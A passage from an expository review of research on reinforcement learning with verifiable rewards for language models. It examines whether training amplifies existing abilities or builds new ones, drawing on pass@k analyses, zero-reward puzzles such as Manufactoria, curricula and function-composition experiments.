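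Training did not always favor the style a model used most at the start. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in TinyGSM's, but ended up using TinyGSM's, which was more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with a similar mix but ended up using the OpenMathInstruct1 style, even though its TinyGSM answers were still more accurate. Its final accuracy was lower than the first model's. Model size also mattered, since the 1-billion-parameter model came to favor prose.

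These experiments show amplification directly, because the researchers knew that every style had come from pretraining. Reinforcement learning also had effects within a single style, making a model pretrained on TinyGSM alone more accurate and its answers more uniform, down to the type of quotation mark around its comments. But the study was very unlikely to find a new kind of solution, because the pretraining collections were built partly from GSM8K's training questions, so the models had already seen worked answers to very similar problems in every style.

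### Zero probability and the sampling budget

The experiments suggest that RLVR tends to stay within what the base model can do, and Wu and colleagues present a theorem that it must. Suppose the base model gives some correct answer a probability of exactly zero. The model is trained only on answers it samples, so this answer never earns a reward, and no update pushes the model toward it. The same is true in every later round. So as the number of attempts grows without limit, the trained model's pass@k can't exceed the base model's.

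The condition almost never holds. A language model computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An exponential is never zero, so every token and every finite answer has some probability. With unlimited attempts, any model would eventually solve every problem, so both success rates compared in the theorem would be 100%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that exact zeros are rare in practice, and they count an answer as within the model's support only if its probability exceeds a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000.

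Both Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues sampled with a common setting that, at each step, keeps only the most likely tokens that together cover 95% of the probability. This gives every other token zero probability, so the model can't produce a solution that needs one of them, however many attempts it gets. Pass@k under this setting may therefore understate what a base model could write.

With ordinary sampling, the number of attempts a training run can make limits which solutions it finds. Suppose a solution takes 1,000 tokens and the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99. The chance of producing the whole solution is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, so a large training run could find it. If each token has a probability of 0.9, the chance is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵, which is effectively zero. Raising the probability per token only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.999, raises the chance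 of producing the whole solution to 37%.

Training can also raise the probability of an answer that was never sampled. All answers depend on the same parameters, so rewarding a step in one solution can make that step more likely in another. The theorem rules this out only for answers with a probability of exactly zero. Experiments on composition can test whether this happens often enough for a model to build long solutions from familiar steps.

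A model that fails all 8,192 attempts at a problem could still have a true success rate as high as 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a training run that made 160 attempts at each of 1,000 such problems would solve about 57 of them at least once, on average.

Wu and colleagues' puzzle tests show that amplification can turn very unlikely solutions into likely ones. One task asks for a colouring of a 20-point network in which no two connected points share a colour. The starting model solved essentially none of these on one attempt, 2% within eight attempts and 90% within 4,096. After ProRL, the model solved 88% on the first try. This looks like a new ability if the starting model gets only eight attempts, but its results with 4,096 suggest that most of the gain is amplification. On a planning task called boxnet, even when both models had 16,384 attempts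 per problem, the starting model solved 35% of the problems and the trained model 49%.

On more conventional benchmarks, the gains were rarer. Wu and colleagues gave the same two models 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming and factual recall, with 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others. Both models solved the same 2,400 questions. The trained model alone solved another 36, and the starting model alone solved 163. Losses outnumbered gains for every model they examined, though sometimes only slightly. After training, one model with 14 billion parameters solved 16 questions it had previously missed but failed on 23 it had previously solved.

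### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object that these comparisons count a correct final answer as a success even when the reasoning behind it is faulty or incomplete. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of guessing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Base models do better than random guessing, but if they often reach correct answers through bad reasoning, pass@k exaggerates what they can really solve.

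Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) There were too many solutions to check by hand, so the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each one several times and checked some of its harder judgements themselves. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning.

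The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but on CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was much smaller on MATH-500 and another competition set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that Minerva's physics problems and free-form answers were too unlike the training problems.

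This is hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, who found sound base-model solutions to most of the hard problems they read. But they read only a few dozen problems, and they used a smaller model on AIME. Wen and colleagues checked far more, but they relied on a judge that makes mistakes and may favor a trained model's tidier solutions. In any case, lucky guesses can't explain every crossing, because the curves also crossed in programming, where a solution is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

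Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding answers alone should improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with correct reasoning, α the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that incorrect reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, the average GRPO advantages are

(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning

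where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. As long as α is greater than β, training favors correct reasoning on average. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, for example, the advantages come to about +1.46 and −0.36.

A faulty argument that reaches the right answer still earns the full reward, so the improvement can be slow. When the researchers repeated the DAPO training, after 180 steps the model was answering most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those answers still rested on flawed reasoning. If a bad habit produces right answers more often than good reasoning does, training strengthens the habit.

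All of this is consistent with the view that RLVR works by amplification. The theorem describes how good reasoning is amplified, and if p is zero, there is no correct reasoning to amplify. The disagreement with Yue and colleagues is mostly about how much good reasoning the base model already produces.

### Why coverage falls

Amplification alone should never lower pass@k. Wu and colleagues show this for an idealized version of training that maximizes the expected score minus the drift penalty. With π₀ as the starting model and β as the penalty's weight (not the β in the formula for reasoning), the best possible model is

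π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If the starting model's chance of success is c, the new chance is

c·e^(1/β) / (1 − c + c·e^(1/β))

which is never less than c. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds of success by 891 would take every problem from 1% to 90%, and pass@256 would rise from 92% to almost 100%. A model that loses a fifth of its problems has suffered some other effect of training.

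In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trace the loss to updates on problems that the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 mathematics problems over 20 passes, with eight attempts at each problem per pass. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its success rate is probably near 1/8. At that rate, the chance that it fails 256 attempts in a row is about 1 in 10¹⁵. More practice on that problem can therefore raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256. The extra practice also keeps concentrating probability on the solutions that the model already favors.

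A small increase in the success rate p raises pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 256, this factor falls from 256 when p is zero to about 4 × 10⁻¹³ when p is 1/8. Yet even in the first training pass, most updates went to problems with at least one success. From the fifth pass to the twentieth, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems, rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

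A falling total could hide new successes, so Chen and colleagues followed 265 problems, taken from three benchmarks, that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of them after two training passes and 38 after twenty. After twenty passes, it could also no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model had solved.

The evidence for the losses is stronger than the evidence for the gains. Most of the 70 gains rested on a single correct solution, and a model whose ability hasn't changed can easily fail 256 times and then succeed once in the next 256 attempts. Only three gains had five or more correct solutions, and even one or two of those might be due to chance, given how many problems the researchers followed. By contrast, the base model had solved 32 of the lost problems at least five times. The study makes a good case that a decline in pass@256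 doesn't rule out new abilities, but it offers only modest evidence that the model acquired any.

### Learning from eight failures

Chen and colleagues tested this more directly by updating the model only on problems it had just failed in all eight attempts. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks they report, but it tended to fall when they used only problems with higher success rates.

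This experiment would have taught the model nothing under the usual GRPO formula, because eight equal scores give eight advantages of zero. Chen and colleagues instead score a failure as −1 and calculate advantages so that equal scores don't cancel out. Each update then makes the eight wrong answers less likely. Probabilities must add up to one, so other answers become more likely.

Suppose a model gives its most likely wrong answer a probability of 0.6, all other wrong answers a combined 0.39, and the correct answer 0.01. If an update halves the probability of that most likely wrong answer and the other answers grow in proportion, the correct answer rises to 0.0175, even though the model never sampled it. The model is still unlikely to succeed on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rises from 92% to 99%.

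It helps that the model can already solve many of these problems occasionally. If it solves a problem 5% of the time, it will fail eight attempts in a row about two times in three, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Some of the improvement may also have little to do with mathematics. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct boxed result anywhere in an answer raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so short training partly teaches the model how to present an answer.

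A training method based on this idea gives most weight to problems with no successes, some weight to those with up to three successes in eight attempts, and none to the rest. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, it stayed within half a point of the base model's score, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it. These figures come from one run per method on one 7-billion-parameter model. They suggest that much of the narrowing is avoidable, but they show little expansion.

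Penalizing a wrong answer makes it less likely without indicating what the model should try instead. The probability it loses goes mostly to answers that were already likely. In familiar mathematics, the correct answer is often among these. On an objective where nearly everything the model writes is wrong, most of that probability would go to other wrong answers.

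## Can reinforcement learning master a task the model never solves?

A model can't learn from a pass-or-fail score until at least one of its attempts succeeds. *What Broke & Why* describes a training run on a task far beyond the base model's ability, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. But Sun and colleagues started with a model that failed every sampled attempt at a family of puzzles and trained it to solve nearly all the puzzles, mainly by rewarding partial success first.

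### The wait for a first success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the trainer samples N attempts per step, the first success takes 1/(pN) steps on average. Sun and colleagues sampled 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, or 768 per step. At a success rate of one in a million, the average wait would be about 1,300 steps, and a run of 1,000 steps would have only a 54% chance of producing a single success. Their runs took about three days per 1,000 steps on 16 high-end graphics processors. At that speed, a success rate of one in a billion would mean an average wait of more than ten years.

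A pass@128 test can't distinguish these cases from each other or from a success rate of 1 in 10,000, at which training would produce a success about every 13 steps.

Training on tasks the model rarely solves is wasteful but possible. In *AMDKernelVault* (2026), on training models to write code for AMD's graphics chips, a 6% success rate means that about 61% of groups of eight attempts give no signal because every attempt fails. The other 39% still contain both successes and failures, so the paper's conclusion that the model cannot learn is too strong. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated negatively with test performance relative to a rival method (r = −0.86), though a weaker model would also fail more often.

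Changing the algorithm can keep the updates from vanishing, but it adds no information about what a successful answer looks like. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several such changes. One method, DAPO, discards groups with equal scores and samples others in their place. This saves computing time, but the model learns nothing from the discarded problems. Another method calculates advantages from the model's uncertainty about each token. The parameters then keep changing, but uncertainty alone doesn't show which of 16 failed attempts came closest to succeeding.

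### A factory game in an invented language

Sun and colleagues needed a task on which a model reliably failed and a program could measure partial success. They chose Manufactoria, a Flash game from 2010, and made it part of their benchmark, DELTA. Robots enter a factory carrying a strip of coloured tape, and the player builds a route that accepts some robots and rejects others. A "puller" removes the colour at the front of the tape and uses it to determine where the robot goes next. A "painter" adds a colour to the end. A robot is accepted if it reaches the exit with the right tape and rejected if it gets caught in an endless loop.

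The researchers replaced the original game's two-dimensional board with a small text language of their own, and put the language's full rules and a worked example in every prompt. They wrote 14 families of puzzles. The main experiment used the HAS family, in which the factory must accept a tape only if it contains a particular run of colours, such as blue followed by three reds. There were 742 training puzzles and 100 test puzzles.

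Sun and colleagues cite the invented language and the new puzzles, and also argue that having only two kinds of component forces a solver to use strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. That seems doubtful for HAS, whose puzzles need only pullers and a standard way of searching for a pattern.

### Partial credit, then all or nothing

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts at each. GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward.

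Next, the researchers rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. Two failed programs could now get different scores, which gave the model something to learn from. But progress stalled after about 100 steps, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed all their tests, probably because partial credit is easy to get on these puzzles. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes every test in which rejection is the right answer.

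Training succeeded when it used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, or nearly 350,000 attempts, the share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%. Then it rose abruptly, and the trained model solved the whole test set. Training included no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The starting model may still have had some chance of success. If its score of zero covers all 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times, which is compatible at the 95% confidence level with an average success rate as high as 1 in 4,300. At that rate, training would have produced a success about every six steps. All-or-nothing training failed, which suggests that the real rate was much lower, though not necessarily zero. After the warm-up, even a rate of 0.01% would have produced about 35 successes over 450 steps, enough for ordinary amplification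 to begin.

Sun and colleagues also tried to shorten the long wait with experience replay. They saved correct answers and added up to three of them to the group when the same puzzle came up again. The sudden rise came earlier, but the model then took longer to reach its final level than with the standard method, probably because the saved answers came from older versions of the model. Replay also can't help until the model has produced a correct answer to save.

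Adding feedback from the verifier also made the rise happen earlier. When an answer failed, the researchers appended the failed tests and let the model continue writing. This made training less stable, and the model often kept its wrong solution despite the failed tests.

### Was the sudden rise a discovery?

Sun and colleagues call the rise "grokking" and describe it as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. The term originally referred to a network that memorizes its training examples and only much later begins to handle new ones, whereas here the training score itself was near zero until the jump.

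A sudden jump can also come from the arithmetic of rewards. Suppose that a single number θ controls the model's chance of success, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). With large groups of attempts, the average GRPO update changes θ at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)), and so p changes at a rate proportional to

(p(1 − p))^(3/2)

This is tiny while successes are rare. Going from 0.01% to 1% takes about four and a half times as long as going from 1% to 99%. With groups of just 16 attempts, the early stretch would be slower still, because most groups would contain no success. A plateau followed by a jump therefore isn't evidence that the model discovered something during the plateau, though a real model, with billions of parameters, may well have done so.

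The model's answers are more informative. The researchers print one answer from before training and part of one from after, both for a factory that must accept any tape containing blue, red, red, red (BRRR). The untrained model already proposed a finite-state machine that tracks how much of the pattern has appeared. But its program left out the component types the language requires, and it rejected a robot at the first colour that broke the pattern. The table shows what each program does with the next colour.

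| Matched so far | Before training: next is blue | Before training: next is red | After training: next is blue | After training: next is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | B | Reject | B | Keep looking |
| B | Reject | BR | B | BR |
| BR | Reject | BRR | B | BRR |
| BRR | Reject | Accept | B | Accept |

The first program has faulty syntax and solves an easier puzzle, accepting tapes that *start* with BRRR. The second program goes back to the right point when a match fails partway. It also sends a robot with an empty tape into an endless loop, which the game treats as a rejection.

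In this example, the model had the strategy before training but lacked a correct version of it in the new language. One pair of answers can't establish what changed across the whole family, but it fits poorly with the idea that the model discovered the strategy at the jump. The model still became substantially more competent, because the strategy was useless until the model could carry it out.

The same researchers saw similar jumps with a 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model on HAS and with the original model on another Manufactoria family, REGEX. Performance on REGEX collapsed when training continued.

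### A puzzle that the warm-up did not unlock

The warm-up failed on PREPEND, a family of puzzles from the next level of difficulty. In these puzzles, the factory must put certain colours, such as blue and red, at the beginning of the tape. The partial score rose a little and then levelled off, and the model never produced a fully correct program.

PREPEND is harder than it sounds because a factory can only remove colours from the front of the tape and add them at the end. One solution is to add a yellow marker at the end, followed by blue and red. The factory then moves the original colours to the back one by one until the marker reaches the front, and removes the marker. A HAS program only has to read the tape once, from front to back, while a PREPEND program has to mark where the original ended and rotate the whole tape.

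Partial credit gives little guidance toward that trick. A program that only adds blue and red at the end is correct for an empty tape, but improving it requires a different procedure, and a program with half of the rotation procedure may pass no more tests than one with none of it. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure to the model's capacity and the difficulty of the family, but the shape of the reward may matter as much. Partial credit helps when the programs that earn it are close to a full solution, and a designer can't always tell in advance whether they will be.

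### Practice on easier problems

A trainer can do without partial credit by starting with tasks the model sometimes solves. Sun and colleagues first trained the model on three basic families of Manufactoria puzzles. They then trained one copy on REGEX puzzles and another on COMPR puzzles before moving both to HAS.

REGEX and COMPR are about equally hard. A REGEX puzzle involves checking whether a tape fits a repeating pattern, which is close to what HAS requires. A COMPR puzzle involves reading the colours as binary digits and checking, for example, whether the number is at least 27. The copy trained on REGEX then mastered HAS almost completely, while the copy trained on COMPR stayed at a low score. Difficulty alone was therefore a poor guide to which training would help. For an unfamiliar objective, a trainer may not know which easier tasks share its structure.

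Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found a similar pattern on a search problem. The model receives a list of connections in a star-shaped network and has to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. Their 1.5-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model got no rewards during training on stars with ten branches of ten points each, and it didn't learn the task with Dr. GRPO or any of three methods meant for sparse rewards. But all four methods worked on stars with three short branches, which the model could solve about 20% of the time at the start.

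Two of the three special methods give credit for individual steps, but they calculate that credit from complete successes. One of them, VinePPO, has the model finish the answer several times from the points before and after a step, and credits the step with any increase in the success rate. If every continuation fails, the rate is zero at both points and the step earns nothing. The failure of these methods is therefore consistent with the Manufactoria result, because a Manufactoria program can earn credit for passing some tests even if no program has ever passed them all.

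Prakash and Buvanesh then estimated the credit with other models that could already solve the hard stars much of the time. About half the steps now received some credit, but training still failed, and the answers often degenerated into repeated words or characters.

Mixing in stars with five branches of five points solved the problem, with no change to the algorithm. Some easier mixtures failed. With two-branch stars, the model learned to try only two branches before answering. With very short branches, it learned to look the answer up directly and never learned to back out of a wrong branch. Mixing in all the sizes together also worked, so the researchers didn't have to know which size would work.

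A model trained only on the five-by-five stars could already solve about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. The larger stars mostly required the same search procedure carried further, so the task was less remote than the initial success rate of zero suggested.

A model may produce some of the practice material itself. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied mathematics problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts. They used reinforcement learning to train a copy of the model to write stepping-stone problems, and practicing on these allowed learning to resume. This is encouraging for objectives without precedent because people don't have to supply the easier tasks. However, mathematics is a favorable case because pretraining text contains many kinds of problems to imitate.

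### Help from a known solution

In several 2026 experiments, researchers got past the zero-reward barrier by giving the model part of an answer, or credit for approaching one. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest comparison, in which an instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters was trained on a single AIME problem. The problem asks how many pairs of integers between −100 and 100 satisfy a certain equation. The equation describes two straight lines, one with 51 valid points and the other with 67. The lines share one of these points, so the answer is 117.

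The model began with a 3.9% success rate. All-or-nothing rewards raised it to 10.2%. The researchers then had another language model read each attempt and give increasing credit for reaching five parts of the known solution, and the success rate rose to 92.2%.

Clay and colleagues conclude that sufficiently detailed rewards can teach behavior with negligible support in the base model. But 3.9% isn't negligible. At that rate, the model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time. They did test a model at zero, which they had made by fine-tuning the original model to avoid the correct answer. It still never gave that answer after training with either reward. With partial credit its average reward climbed to about 0.6, so it relearned some of the steps without reaching the end. (A model trained to avoid an answer may be harder to teach than one that has never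 met it.)

A model's starting success rate also only partly predicted how much it would improve with all-or-nothing rewards. In a simpler test, models had to produce one particular line from a film. A model that began at 3.5% reached 99.9%, whereas the AIME model had gained little from a similar start. Another began at 0.5% and reached 10%, and a model that had never produced the line in 10,000 samples stayed at zero. When the reward instead measured how closely the output matched the line, letter by letter, the model that began at 0.5% reached nearly 50%. Computing that reward requires already having the entire answer, so the result is little evidence about objectives for which nobody has one.

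Other methods supply part of a solution directly. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the model the opening of a correct solution during training and has it write the rest. The update leaves out the supplied part, and the model gets no such help when tested. This let the model learn from many problems that ordinary GRPO could not use.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a few complete solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it had failed to solve in 256 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions to these problems and then ran GRPO on a larger set. Across five starting models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. So few solutions can't have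 covered much mathematics. They told the teacher to check its work and try several approaches to each problem, and those habits may have accounted for much of the gain.

Both methods need someone who can already solve the problem, or at least begin to. By contrast, the tests in the Manufactoria warm-up checked only what a factory did with each tape, so the designers could have written them without knowing how to build the factory. They did have to break success into many separate cases, some of which an imperfect factory would pass. Many objectives can be divided this way, but perhaps not one that depends on a single final event, such as opening a lock.

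### Long training without hints

ProRL tests how much prolonged training can achieve. It starts well past the base-model stage, with a model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. As Wu and colleagues describe it, ProRL modifies GRPO to keep the model exploring over a long run. It skips groups of answers that all receive the same score, and it sets separate limits on how far an update can raise or lower a token's probability. It also penalizes drift from a reference model, which it periodically replaces with a more recent version of the model being trained so that the penalty doesn't keep tying the model to its starting point.

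ProRL's developers presented it as evidence that long training extends what a model can solve. Wu and colleagues tested this claim on Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, focusing on tasks that the developers had identified as hard for the starting model. On nine of these tasks, the starting model and the ProRL model both solved every problem when given enough attempts. In one set of graph-colouring puzzles, training raised the success rate on a single attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

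On three tasks, the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when both were given many attempts. One of these tasks asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals. Training raised the single-attempt score from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the problems and the trained model solved 30%.

The trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on the remaining three tasks: a one-dimensional version of the ARC grid puzzles, a larger graph-colouring task and the planning task boxnet. Boxnet is the most persuasive case. The trained model led by 14 points there at 16,384 attempts per problem, so on at least 14% of the problems it succeeded and the starting model failed.

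After 16,384 failures on any one of those problems, the model could still have a success rate of about 1 in 5,500 on it, and a long training run could find solutions that rare. Training on the easier boxnet problems could also have made the harder ones solvable, as training on the smaller stars did for the larger ones. Either way, the model learned to solve problems that it could not solve in practice before, without anyone showing it their solutions.

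## Can reinforcement learning build new procedures from skills a model already has?

A model may be able to carry out every step of a task and still almost never complete it. Reward training might then go beyond amplification by teaching the model to combine the steps into a complete solution. To test this, researchers need to know which steps a model can already carry out, so they mostly use invented tasks.

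### Combining string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by deleting the vowels or interleaving two strings. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16, which removes repeated neighbouring letters and so turns "tiheass" into "tiheas". The starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first worked out the output of single functions with their definitions in view. The researchers kept its correct answers, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on these prompts and answers, so that it had to learn each function by name.

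In the second stage the model met nested functions, where the output of one is the input of the next. The researchers trained it on combinations of some functions and tested it on combinations of others. (Three pairs among the 25 do the same thing under different names, so a few test functions may have been less new than they looked.)

Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two nested functions and close to zero on three or more. With training on nested pairs, accuracy reached 64% on new pairs. It also rose from 5% or less to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never trained on more than two.

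The researchers also tried rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce its own successful attempts. With the same starting model and training pairs, this method reached only 15% on new pairs and never more than 2.6% on three functions.

On the hard problems, the advantage of reinforcement learning grew with more attempts. With five nested functions, a model trained on both single functions and pairs led the starting model by 4 percentage points when each had one attempt per problem, and by about 25 points when each had 1,024. Yue and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where the starting model overtook the trained model as attempts increased. On at least about a quarter of the five-function problems, the trained model found a correct answer and the starting model failed in all 1,024 attempts.

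Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the errors on three-function problems. Before training on pairs of functions, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting, often by handling one function and then stopping. Afterwards none did, and the most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

The first stage may have caused some of the original weakness, because training on about 116,000 answers that each dealt with one function could easily teach a model to stop after one. Reinforcement learning may then have restored a general habit of working through nested code, which Llama had surely seen plenty of. Even so, the model was applying that habit to functions it had never combined.

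The habit also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding pairs of string functions to the training raised it to 35%. None of this reinforcement learning used Countdown puzzles. A model trained on the string pairs that had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely.

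### A grammar with checkable steps

The string experiment used Llama, and nobody outside Meta knows exactly what Llama's pretraining contained. Reward training may therefore have amplified ways of combining functions that the model had already learned, as Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) argue in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They avoided this problem by pretraining a small model from scratch on a language they had invented.

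The language has 20 letters, and each can expand into one or more fixed strings. If b can expand into dff, the model may replace b with dff or contract dff back into b. No two letters share a string, so a contraction is never ambiguous. The model was pretrained on random chains of these steps, with no target.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model toward a goal. They expanded one letter into a long word, and the model had to reduce the word to that letter, writing out each step. The verifier gave a reward of 1 if each line began with the word that ended the previous line and the last line ended with the right letter. It did not check whether any step obeyed the grammar.

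Answers could be at most 256 tokens long. At Difficulty 1, a solution made of single steps just fits. Each level after that, up to Difficulty 5, adds one step, so the harder problems require a shortcut. A merged step (a "macro" in the paper) combines successive contractions. For example, if ae contracts to c and bc contracts to a, a merged step turns bae directly into a. A parallel step makes two unrelated contractions at once, such as dffae into bc. Both are legitimate because they only compress steps that the grammar allows, and any other shortcut is spurious.

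With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved 10 of 16 test problems at Difficulty 1, three at Difficulty 2, one at Difficulty 3 and none at Difficulties 4 and 5. After GRPO training on only the first three levels, the model solved problems at both Difficulty 4 and Difficulty 5 within 16 attempts.

The length limit explains some of this contrast, because with more room the pretrained model might have solved some of the same problems one step at a time. But it also failed on six of the Difficulty 1 problems, where a solution made of single steps fit within the limit, so it was also poor at working toward a goal.

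The shortcuts appeared in a definite order. At first, the model succeeded mainly through single steps, which became more reliable. Merged steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single steps by around iteration 12,500, while parallel steps came later and increased steadily. New merged rules appeared fastest around iteration 10,000. By the end, most merged steps repeated rules the model had used at earlier checkpoints, which suggests that it had built up a stock of procedures rather than finding a new shortcut by luck each time.

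### Why copying successes spreads mistakes

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model by rejection fine-tuning on the same prompts. It improved faster than the GRPO-trained model at first, then stalled. It also tried many shortcuts, but most were spurious, whereas a growing share of the GRPO-trained model's shortcuts were legitimate.

The difference comes from what each method does with failures. Rejection fine-tuning copies a successful attempt whole, including any invalid step that happened to be in it. GRPO also makes failed attempts less likely. Suppose that n attempts in a group of G succeed, and that a certain kind of step appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. Adding up the advantages of the attempts that contain the step gives GRPO's net push on it:

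√(n(G − n)) · (k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n))

The push on a step is positive if the step is more common among successes than among failures, and negative if it is less common. The experiment used groups of four attempts. If two attempts succeed, and a spurious step appears in one success and both failures, the push is 2 × (½ − 1) = −1, so the step becomes less likely. Rejection fine-tuning copies only the successful answers, half of which contain the step, so it can't take into account that the step was more common in the failures.

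The derivation simplifies the real update. Abdulsalam and colleagues show that, with unlimited samples and tiny updates, both methods would initially push the model in the same direction. The harm comes from repeatedly copying small batches of successes.

### Practice at taking one step after another

The researchers generated the pretraining text themselves, so they could test what it had to contain. A setting called ρ controlled how heavily the generator weighted contractions. If a word allowed three expansions and one contraction, the contraction had a 1 in 4 chance at ρ = 1 and a 4 in 7 chance at ρ = 4, the value in the main experiment. A higher ρ also makes consecutive contractions more likely.

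After pretraining with a low ρ, reinforcement learning never reliably produced merged or parallel steps. With a higher ρ, these steps appeared sooner and in greater numbers. To test whether the frequency of contractions or their order mattered, the researchers made another pretraining set with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2, but fewer in a row. The model trained on it behaved much like the one pretrained at ρ = 1.

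So the model needed to know the single steps and also to have seen them in sequence. A merged step is a compressed version of such a sequence, so pretraining had supplied more of the eventual procedure than just the separate rules.

### Merged steps in a larger model

Each merged step in the grammar is a particular string, so the small model could have memorized whichever strings earned a reward. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which Qwen3-4B had to simplify Boolean circuits (lists of logic gates such as AND and OR). They replaced the gate names with meaningless tokens and changed the variable names in every problem. They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach the model what each gate did and how to remove one gate at a time, then used GRPO to reward correct final answers of no more than 128 tokens.

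The fine-tuned model solved 39 of the 40 test circuits that were short enough to simplify one gate at a time within the limit. It rarely solved any of the longer ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels with 16 attempts. The researchers checked every line of these solutions and found no errors. Each solution contained at least one merged step.

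None of the four merged simplifications in the table appeared in the supervised examples. XOR is true when exactly one of its inputs is true, so Y XOR Y is always false.

| Merged simplification | Required during GRPO | Correct uses on test circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X XOR (Y XOR Y) → X | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| X AND (Y XOR NOT Y) → X | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| X OR (Y XOR Y) → X | No | 7 of 9 |
| (X AND Y) OR X → X | No | 0 of 11 |

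The third row is the best evidence that the model learned an operation rather than a set of strings. In each of the first three rules, part of the expression has a constant value and drops out. The model extended this idea a short way, from two cases to a closely related third that training had never required. The fourth rule, absorption, works differently, and the model never used it. Textbooks on Boolean algebra cover absorption, so its absence also suggests that the model wasn't just recalling textbook rules from pretraining.

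### More reliable steps or better combinations?

Reinforcement learning might also help a model solve long problems by making each step more reliable, without teaching it anything about combining steps. If the steps are independent, their success rates multiply. A model that gets each of eight steps right 70% of the time will solve the whole problem only 6% of the time. At 95% per step, it will solve the problem about 66% of the time.

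Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this explanation with four disguised algebraic systems, including moves on a Rubik's cube and arithmetic in a letter code. They used GRPO to train Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, mostly instruction-tuned, on problems that combined two elements. The test problems chained two to five such operations. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%.

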